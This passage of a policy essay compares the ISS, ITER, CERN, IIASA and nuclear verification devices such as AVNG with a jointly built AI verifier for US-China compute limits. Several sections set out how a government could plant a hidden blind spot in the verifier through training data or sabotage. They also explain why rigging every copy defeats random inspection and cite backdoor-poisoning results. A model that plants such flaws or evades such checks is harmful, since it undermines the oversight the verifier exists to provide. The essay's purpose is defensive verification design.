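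The difference may be how much harm a pause would do. ExoMars could wait in a clean room, and the German team could switch its telescope to safe mode, but nobody could safely switch off the ISS with seven people aboard. ITER is in between, because its Members could have paused Russian work, but only by adding to an already embarrassing delay. This explanation seems plausible, but it was designed to fit one case, the ISS, and none of the others really tests it.

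#### The host's politics

Germany froze its official scientific cooperation with Russia within days of the invasion, and the work at both German laboratories stopped soon afterwards. The German team also switched off eROSITA. All three cases fit the idea that the host or home government decided the outcome.

France does not fit the idea that the host country's policy determines whether Russian scientists stay. It hosts ITER, where Russian staff kept working, and ESRF, where collaborations stopped. It also co-hosts CERN, which dropped the Russian institutes but kept those from Dubna. A single French policy on Russian scientists could hardly have produced all three outcomes. The idea also doesn't explain the case of the space station, which has no host country in orbit.

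ITER probably kept Russia for several of these reasons. The treaty ruled out expulsion, and a freeze would have delayed the reactor and probably angered China and India, which had not joined the sanctions. European governments therefore exempted ITER from the sanctions. But India is also a shareholder in FAIR, and the European shareholders froze Russian work there with little apparent difficulty, so having one or two non-Western members is not enough to protect Russia.

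The table's ten rows are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they concern one excluded country and one war, and governments made many of the decisions in the same few weeks. Germany took part in nearly all the decisions, directly or through a European body. Only the ISS and ITER are large facilities that geopolitical rivals control together, and two cases are too few to show which of the three explanations is right.

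### Does dependence create hostages?

Dependence may have kept the station going, but it also gave Russia a way to threaten its partners. Rogozin's message on the first day of the war was close to a ransom demand. The danger is real, because NASA's earlier reliance on the Soyuz had already led Congress to relax its law on payments to Russia. On this view, an irreplaceable partner will eventually use its position to win concessions on other issues.

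The usual answer is that hostages can keep the peace if both sides hold them. Rulers once exchanged relatives to make their promises believable, and the economist Thomas Schelling took the practice seriously as a model for agreements between enemies. Rogozin could not have let the station fall without losing Russian modules and endangering Russian cosmonauts, and his agency depended on American electricity. His threats won Russia no general relief from sanctions, and Russia never gave notice that it would withdraw.

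That balance changes as one side finds substitutes. NASA can now raise the orbit with American ships and has ordered its own deorbit vehicle, while Russia still needs American electricity. Even so, NASA agreed in July 2026 to two more years with Russia, and a NASA spokesman told TASS in November that the seat exchanges would also continue. NASA probably still needs the Russian segment, but its willingness to continue as it becomes less dependent on Russia suggests that it also values a working partner.

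Germany and Russia depended on each other to operate the eROSITA telescope, but the German team still switched it off because it was willing to give up its own data to end the cooperation.

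## Where does the comparison with an AI verifier break down?

Russia and the United States could threaten each other over the space station, but neither wanted it to stop working. ITER's Members likewise all want a working reactor. A government that helps build an AI verifier may not want it to work properly, because it could gain from a flaw that nobody else notices.

A government that secretly plans to exceed an agreed limit on the computing used to train AI models would do best with a verifier that works properly on its rival's data centres but overlooks its own violation. It would have little reason to leave the agreement or make the verifier break down. The engineers it sends to the project might be able to give the verifier this blind spot. ITER needed most of a year to explain leaking pipes that nobody had tampered with. A deliberate flaw would be harder to find, since the people behind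 it would know which tests it had to pass.

Years of smooth cooperation on a shared AI verifier would be weaker evidence of a government's intentions than they are at ITER. Russia's steady deliveries to ITER are good evidence that it wants the reactor, but a government planning to cheat would also send good engineers to a verifier project and meet every deadline.

### Checking a result elsewhere

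Physicists rarely have to rely on one machine. The British team that went to Moscow in 1969 measured the Soviet plasma with its own laser, and other laboratories then built similar machines. CERN's collider has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, run by separate teams. Each team had found the Higgs boson independently when CERN announced the discovery in July 2012.

A government that doubts a verifier's answer often cannot repeat the analysis with its own software, because the answer rests on its rival's secret records, which it has agreed not to see. It could ask to have the same verifier run again, but that would probably repeat any mistake. A second verifier from a different team would be a better check, but the rival would have to trust that one with its secrets too. The rival may also have given the verifier false records, a problem fusion physicists do not face when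 they measure plasma.

### Copying and speed

A Partner that leaves the space station can keep its own modules but cannot take home a working station. An AI verifier is a trained model, stored as a computer file that anyone with full access can copy. A government that left with a copy could privately test records on it to find ones the verifier misreads, and the countries still using the verifier might never know. The countries sharing the verifier could prevent copying by locking the model inside sealed hardware, but their own engineers would then find it harder to inspect.

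Large facilities also take decades. The first crew moved into the space station 16 years after the United States proposed it, and ITER's research should start 28 years after its founding treaty. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a verifier that took ten years to agree on would have to check data centres and training methods that its designers had never seen. Frequent updates would help, but the partners would have to recheck the verifier after each one, and each would give a dishonest partner another chance to cheat. A verifier that measured one narrow thing, such as how many hours certain chips had run, would probably become outdated more slowly.

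### Measuring each other's bombs

Three nuclear projects are closer precedents than any reactor or space station, because governments worked together on equipment for checking one another.

The earliest was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not ratify it until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Reagan administration thought estimates from distant seismometers were too imprecise. It preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion.

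The two governments tried the methods on real bombs. Each set one off at its own test site and let the other's scientists measure it, first in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on secrets (Reagan Library, 1988). The administration had been promoting CORRTEX for years and could hardly have analysed the second result by then, so its statement is weak evidence on its own. But the Soviet Union did accept the method in a 1990 protocol to the treaty.

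Each side also worried that the other's instruments might collect secrets about its bombs. The protocol, printed with the text of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), deals with this in several steps.

1. The inspecting side sends its equipment for a first examination, with circuit diagrams. The country conducting the test has 45 days to approve it or say what is unacceptable.
2. Before a test that it wants to measure with cables, the inspecting side delivers two identical sets of the main recording equipment in sealed containers.
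3. The testing country picks one set for use, and adds its own seals.
4. It may examine the other set in private for up to 30 days.
5. For the cables that go into the ground, it first mixes the two sets at random and then chooses.

The inspecting side could not predict which set its rival would examine, so hiding a device in either one was risky.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never had a Soviet test to measure under the rules they had spent years demanding. Soviet and later Russian teams could still measure American tests until those stopped in September 1992.

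### How an information barrier works

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away without the cooperation of the country conducting it. Plutonium in a sealed container is easier to hide. In 1996, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could permanently monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, even while its shape and composition were still secret. Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties decided not to have inspectors confirm that an object was really part of a warhead, because that would have put more secrets at risk.

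Ordinary detectors would have shown the inspectors too much. The engineers therefore enclosed the detectors in an information barrier, a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures that lets out only a few agreed answers. Their device, AVNG, measures the radiation from a closed container and shows the answers to three questions with red or green lights.

- Does the container hold plutonium?
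- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons plutonium?
- Is there more than an agreed mass of plutonium, which was 2 kilograms in the version Russia built?

A container with 3.5 kilograms of plutonium at a ratio of 0.07 should give three green lights. One kilogram at a ratio of 0.25 should give one green light and two red.

Both sides have to check such a device before they can use it. In certification, the inspected side checks that it is safe and leaks no secrets. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the features that make this easier. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that clears when the power goes off. If someone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

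Authentication is the inspecting side's check that the device works as stated and hides nothing. AVNG has an open mode for this, in which inspectors can measure plutonium that is not secret and see all the data behind the device's lights. The measuring computer receives no signal about which mode is on, so it should treat secret and open samples alike. This gives inspectors a reason to rely on the lights when they can see nothing else.

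The two checks conflict when each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) suggests building several copies together. The inspected side certifies them all, and the inspecting side then picks one at random for use and at least one more to take home and examine.

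Suppose there are ten copies and the inspected side has secretly rigged five. It succeeds only if the copy in use is rigged and the one the inspectors take home is clean. The chance of this is

$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{5}{9}\approx 28\%.$$

If the inspectors take three copies home, the cheat's best strategy is to rig only two, which succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. This assumes that an examination always finds the tampering.

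### Three days in Sarov

American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States then paid for the AVNG itself, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov built it. Russian and American specialists had agreed on the specifications and discussed the design at many joint meetings.

The laboratory demonstrated the device over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's measurements. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the observers satisfied themselves that the video was genuine. Each morning they handed over an object the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording.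 They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and they chose which plutonium sample to measure next.

The samples had Russian certificates stating their mass and composition, and American specialists had checked the measurement data behind the certificates. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the lights gave the correct result every time. On the last day, the operators filled in a groove that marked one container as unclassified, so that the device would treat it as classified. They also opened a door during a secure measurement and switched off the power, and the device shut down as designed.

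This success was limited. Thron and colleagues say that authentication generally cannot give absolute confidence and depends on many layers of partial checks. MacArthur (2011), in *Joint Development*, concludes that building a device together helps to answer "Could it work?" but does not directly answer "Is it working?" He also warns of a false sense of security.

Earlier problems with the two American prototypes support that warning. The prototypes sometimes failed in secure mode but not in open mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic data. Testing is also difficult because inspectors cannot independently check a secret reference sample. They have to test the device on unclassified plutonium that may be quite unlike the material it will measure. An AI verifier would have the same problem if engineers could test it only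 on public records and then had to trust its reading of secret ones.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, seven years before the demonstration. Its working group found no technical problem that would prevent inspections, and the lawyers had nearly finished a model agreement. Shea says a separate American–Russian plutonium agreement drew attention away from the initiative, and neither President George W. Bush nor Putin supported it as their predecessors had. In a later conference summary, Shea writes that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

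Specialists started work on the equipment in December 1997, so it took more than eleven years to demonstrate a device that answers three yes-or-no questions.

### Norway plays a nuclear power

Britain and Norway are allies, but they were unequal partners, because only Britain has nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help Norway learn to make them. In 2007 they began work on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could watch another country dismantle a nuclear weapon. The two countries presented the project to the treaty's members in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010).

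In a 2009 exercise, Norway played an imaginary nuclear power called Torland and dismantled a mock warhead while British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They swapped roles in 2010, which let each side experience both protecting its secrets and inspecting the other side.

The two countries also designed an information barrier together, which they wanted to be simple and fairly cheap. The UK Government says both sides must approve such equipment, confirming that it cannot collect sensitive information and can do only the agreed tasks. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two countries were still working on the barrier in 2015. It also describes six exercises in which students, including Russians and Americans, tested what gives inspectors confidence.

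No treaty has used the barrier, because no treaty in force lets foreign inspectors verify that a country has dismantled its warheads. Lack of political demand also kept AVNG out of service, so neither project shows that such equipment would fail in real use. Neither shows that it would stop a party determined to cheat. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron expressly exclude the case in which one party is not committed to the agreement, the case that matters most to anyone who needs a verifier.

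### Putting a trained model behind the barrier

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron say neither side should be allowed to put a "black box" into the system, meaning any part the other does not fully understand. They want simple parts, no unnecessary functions and enough documentation for an outsider to build a replica. The space station worked on nearly the opposite principle, since a Partner could withhold details of the inside of its module.

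A large trained model breaks these rules even if neither government hides any files. Both governments can have every number in the model and still not know how it will behave on new records. Present methods sometimes find concealed behaviour that researchers have planted in a model, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success only in controlled settings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that results vary greatly with how the model was trained. A clean result therefore cannot rule out concealed behaviour.

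A flaw introduced in training undermines random selection because it is in every copy of the model. Engineers can compare two copies digit by digit, which is easier than comparing two radiation detectors, and would quickly find a copy that someone had altered, but this comparison would not reveal a flaw that all the copies share. If examination cannot find the flaw either, rigging all ten copies is no longer reckless, and the chance of success rises from 28 per cent to 100 per cent.

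The processor may also be a black box. An inspector can study a circuit board with a few standard parts, but a modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and a thorough examination may destroy it. Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, writes that even in nuclear verification, gaining trust in equipment has become a primary challenge as the electronics grow more complex.

The barrier would still be useful, because a yes-or-no answer can leak very little. That helps a lot with certification but does almost nothing for authentication, because restricting the answer to yes or no doesn't make a dishonest one easier to detect. The inspected side could probably be satisfied much sooner than the inspecting side.

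### Did physical facilities face the same dangers?

One could reply that big science was never as free of security concerns as this comparison suggests. Intelligence agencies took an interest in IIASA, and Roscosmos may have removed a cosmonaut from a flight because he photographed SpaceX's secrets. In August 2018 the ISS crew found a small drilled hole in a docked Soyuz. Rogozin suggested that someone might have made it deliberately. Russian media later accused an American astronaut, and NASA rejected the accusation.

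*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) supports part of this reply. It was written by specialists who look for weaknesses in security devices. They say they frequently find nuclear safeguards measures that look reassuring but would do little against a malicious opponent. Their experience is a warning against assuming that a detector in a metal box is safe because people can see and touch it.

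The reply is convincing about espionage. Partners at these facilities tolerated spies, and an AI verifier's partners would have to as well, though they would have more to lose. The reply is much less convincing about sabotage. Whoever drilled the hole in the station, instruments registered the falling pressure and the crew sealed the hole the same day. A saboteur on board would also have been endangering themselves. If sabotage made a verifier wrongly clear a data centre, no instrument would register the error, and the government responsible would be safer than before. Its rival might learn of the error only from a spy or a defector, or when the forbidden model was already in use.

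## Which arrangements would suit joint development of an AI verifier?

There seems to be no published plan for who would build, pay for and staff an AI verifier shared by rivals. Most proposals for international AI institutions would create a laboratory to develop advanced AI, and work on verification is mostly about how to check.

### Plans for shared laboratories

The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed CERN as a model for AI research in 2017, and "CERN for AI" has since become a common slogan. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed European version in January 2025. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The Oxford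 Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists a more recent blueprint for multinational development.

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill argue that a commercial organisation is a better guide than a physics laboratory, because AGI will mainly have commercial uses. Their model is Intelsat, founded in 1964, which owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns the idea into a draft treaty. A small group of democratic countries would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that companies could develop AGI while investors from many countries own shares in them.

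China would have little reason to trust a verifier that the United States could control with 52 per cent of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

### Work on verification

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine how states could verify five families of AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think investing in research now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of checks, including security features on chips, devices attached to data-centre networks, and protection for whistleblowers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the nuclear agency's methods one by one.

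An AI verifier could read the records that such checks produce. Shumailov and colleagues come closest to this with a trusted model that acts as a go-between, and Duddu and He designed their system so that several parties can each check evidence of what ran. Neither design specifies which government hires the engineers or who can reject the finished model.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

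The United States and China, the two governments most likely to need a verifier, have hardly begun to discuss verification. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. In Lima later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed.

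US-China talks on AI resumed in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site udn.com. The governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary in 华尔街见闻, called for them next to define a serious risk and to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Bessent expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

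Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements from the meeting do not mention this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next round of AI talks was due on 27 November, but there seems to be no public account of what it achieved.

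Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Less than a week after the meeting, the press reported that Washington was planning new tariffs. The two countries' trade truce runs out in January 2027, according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs*. The Singapore newspaper Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* (2026) reports that in early December members of Congress were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Building a verifier jointly would therefore require better relations than the two countries have now, and the project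 would have to be able to continue if relations got worse again.

### Four arrangements and six tasks

Building a verifier involves writing its specification, collecting data, providing hardware, training the model, testing it and accepting it for use. The table compares how the four main arrangements would probably work if the United States and China were the only members. The ratings and the choices for each task below are the author's inferences from how the facilities worked, and none of them built an AI system.

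| Arrangement | Equal control | Detection of tampering | Speed | Survival of a rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national parts with signed interfaces (ISS) | Strong over one's own part | Weak inside the other side's part | Fairly quick, because both work at once | Each keeps its own parts, which may be useless alone |
| Allocated components and unanimity (ITER) | Strong, because either side can block | Fair, if parts come with full documentation | Slow | Membership survives, but deliveries may stop |
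| Pooled cash and international staff (CERN) | Strong only with equal votes and a site neither controls | Good, if both sides' engineers see everything | Quick once the money arrives | Whoever controls the site keeps most of it |
| Small institute in a neutral country (IIASA) | Strong, with equal dues and divided posts | Good for open work, poor for secret work | Quick for small tasks | Good, because little is at stake |

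With only two members, CERN's voting rules would offer no faster way out of a deadlock than ITER's.

### Writing the specification

The specification sets the questions the verifier must answer, the records it reads and how certain its answers must be. Small choices in it can determine whether a country counts as compliant.

Suppose a treaty limits any one training job to $3\times10^{25}$ calculations. Records show that 10,000 chips worked on a job for 90 days, and each chip can do $10^{15}$ calculations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the total depends on $u$, the share of their capacity they actually used:

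$$10^{4}\times10^{15}\times(90\times86{,}400)\times u\approx7.8\times10^{25}\,u.$$

If $u$ was 35 per cent, the job took about $2.7\times10^{25}$ calculations and was legal. At 40 per cent it took $3.1\times10^{25}$ and broke the treaty. The engineers have to agree in advance how to estimate $u$ and when the verifier should return "cannot tell".

A small institute in a neutral country would suit this work. It would need perhaps a few dozen people and no secret information, and the two governments could pay equal dues, as the superpowers did at IIASA. Officials could test drafts on invented records in their own countries, as European ministries did when they ran the RAINS model themselves. The institute would only advise, and the two governments would sign the final text, as NASA and the Russian agency signed their interface documents. Both governments would keep a copy, so little would be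 lost if they stopped working together.

The institute might not be able to stay as relaxed as IIASA was, because a text used to decide who has broken a treaty would attract lawyers and intelligence officers from the start.

### Supplying the data

The verifier would learn from sample records, some honest and some showing a violation. Neither government is likely to hand over real secret records for this, so each would have to declassify old ones or write realistic imitations.

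ITER's method of in-kind contributions fits best. Each government would supply and pay for half the samples, because only its own engineers know what its data-centre records look like. Both sides' engineers would then read every sample, and either side could remove any of them without giving a reason.

That right would be valuable because a small amount of bad data can do a lot of damage. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a simple backdoor, and that this number did not rise with model size. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so a subtler one might not be as easy to plant.

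A government that can remove samples from the verifier's data could also remove those that most resemble the way it plans to cheat. A limit on removals would help, but each side would then have to accept some samples it distrusts. Reviewing the data would also be slow. The ISS method, in which each side keeps its own half closed, would be quicker, but neither side could check the other's half for planted samples.

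### Providing the hardware

American export law limits the choice of chips. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, according to AsiaOne. To use newer American chips, a joint computer centre in China would need an exception from Washington. Chinese officials might distrust those chips anyway, and American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese chips.

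For this task, separate national machines seem better than a shared one. Each country would build and pay for its own computers, and would keep a complete machine if the cooperation ended. They would sign an interface document covering the arithmetic, the input and the output. No controlled chip would have to cross a border, though the document itself might need an export licence, as drawings for the space station did. Neither government could fully inspect the other's computers, but both could run the same model on the same test records and compare the answers.

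The comparison is difficult because chips of different designs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Two machines that nobody has tampered with can therefore produce results that differ in the last digits, and sometimes in the answer. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* to making a model's output exactly repeatable. Whole-number arithmetic would avoid most of the rounding, probably with some loss of accuracy.

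### Training the model

Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together, so the partners cannot each build half of it, the way ITER's Members divided the vacuum vessel. One mixed team with a common budget makes more sense, and CERN is the nearest example. But the engineers should probably remain employees of their own governments, so that each government gets its information from someone it already trusts.

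A government could also check the training afterwards. Suppose the team saves the model's state 1,000 times during training. An engineer could take one saved state home, rerun the next stretch of training on her own country's machines, and check whether the result matches the next saved state. If someone had tampered with 20 of the 1,000 stretches, rerunning 100 chosen at random would find at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. If only one stretch had been altered, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. Rerunning everything would find any altered stretch, but each government that did so would pay for a second complete training run. Small differences between chips could again mask changes made by a careful saboteur. Rerunning the training also would not reveal a flaw in data that both sides had already accepted.

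A government that can rerun all the training can also make its own copy of the verifier, so the partners would have to choose between letting both governments check the training fully and keeping the finished model secret from them.

### Testing and accepting it

National teams would test the verifier hard, but they might not report everything they found. If a Chinese team found a way to fool the verifier that only American data centres could use, the team would report it at once. But many tricks would work for either country, and either government might prefer to keep one secret for its own use.

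The neutral institute could therefore hire outside testers and pay them for each flaw they report. Each government would also run private tests, because it needs to convince itself. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would be a small step toward joint testing, although two governments can compare methods without testing anything together.

ITER's unanimity rule is the obvious choice for accepting a verifier. A government will not rely on a verifier that a chair or a majority has forced on it, so each must be able to reject it. To prevent endless delay, the rules could give each side a fixed time to object, like the 45 days for examining cables in the nuclear testing protocol. The old version should stay in service until both sides accept a new one, and its approval should renew automatically unless one side gives notice, as CERN's cooperation agreements do. A government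 could then stop the checks only by openly saying so. The drawback is that the two countries might rely for years on a verifier that is out of date with how their companies train AI.

### Sanctions in the third year

Suppose the two governments start work in 2028, and in 2030 the United States imposes sanctions on China after a crisis over Taiwan. The sanctions bar Americans from paying, supplying or advising the Chinese bodies in the project. By then the partners have finished the specification and one training run, but half the testing remains. Under the ITER and CERN models, the work takes place at a joint site in a third country, and that country adopts the American sanctions.

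| Arrangement | What the United States keeps | What China keeps | What a restart needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Its own parts and the interface documents | Its own parts and the interface documents | New licences and updated parts |
| ITER | Its vote and a claim on work at the site | Its vote, but little or no access to the site | An exemption or an end to the sanctions |
| CERN | Access to the site, data and model | What its engineers remember or took home | A new agreement, and probably a new model |
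| IIASA | The specification and test methods | The specification and test methods | Little more than money |

None of these leaves a working verifier that both governments accept. Stopping work on a verifier before it enters service would endanger no one, unlike stopping work on the ISS, so the project would be closer to ExoMars. Once the verifier was in use, a pause would leave each government unable to check the other during a crisis, which would give both a stronger reason to continue. The project is therefore probably at greatest risk before the verifier enters service.

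The CERN model does worst here because one side could end up with a nearly finished verifier and the other with nothing. The ITER model leaves both governments in the best legal position, because neither could expel the other and they could resume joint work without a new treaty.

Choosing an arrangement for each task, as above, would leave each government with the specification, the data, the saved training states and its own computers. Either could finish a verifier alone, but the other would have no reason to believe that verifier's answers. The partners could still resume joint work within months instead of starting over.

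The rival powers could improve the project's chances by agreeing that sanctions will not cover it, as the European Union exempted ITER. An American president could probably promise this for his own orders, but a later Congress could override the promise by law. Even with an exemption, payments, visas and shipments might stall because banks and suppliers tend to avoid anything close to sanctions.

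### The case for two verifiers

The United States and China could instead each build their own verifier and use it to check the other.

The best argument for this is that it keeps the rival's engineers away from the verifier that checks their own country. No Chinese engineer could plant a blind spot in the American verifier, or study it during development and take that knowledge home. Each government would choose its own staff, pay its own bills and update its verifier without asking its rival for data or chips. Sanctions in the third year would not stop either project. There is also a precedent. Governments used the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests, under which each side brought its own instruments, but they never put the jointly specified plutonium detector, AVNG, into service.

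Each country would have to let its rival's verifier read its secret records, so it would want to run the model on its own territory and control the output. With three permitted answers ("yes", "no" and "cannot tell"), one check can release at most $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits. Four checks a year would release about six bits, roughly enough to identify one letter of the alphabet. Even one bit can matter if the model has been rigged so that its answer reveals whether a certain weapons project exists, but the host country can limit the risk by keeping the number of checks low. The inspecting government would still need sealed hardware or some other proof that its rival had run the right model on genuine records, and this would also be true of a shared verifier.

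Both governments could also run both verifiers on every set of records. If each verifier misses a given violation 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both models might learn from similar records and make the same mistakes. False alarms would also become more common. Suppose each verifier wrongly reports a violation in 5 per cent of checks. With four checks a year in each country, one shared verifier would raise at least one false alarm in about 34 per cent of years. Two verifiers with independent errors would do so in about 56 per cent.

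The main weakness of this plan is that the two verifiers could disagree. An American verifier might report a Chinese violation while the Chinese one finds nothing, and each government would believe its own. A government that wanted an excuse to leave the agreement could build a verifier that exaggerates violations. In principle, a verifier that both sides had accepted before the dispute would remove that excuse, which is the main reason to build one together.

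The governments could reduce this problem by writing one specification and requiring each verifier to pass the same tests before it enters service, on records that both sides have agreed how to judge. The tests would not settle every dispute, but they would expose a verifier that often accuses the innocent. Each government would build, staff and pay for its own verifier and host the machines that run its rival's. The only joint body would be a small institute, in a country both accept, to maintain the specification and the tests. Given relations between the United States and China in late 2026, this arrangement looks more achievable than a fully shared verifier. Keeping the verifiers separate also sacrifices less than it might seem, because the hardest disputes would be about the evidence under either plan.
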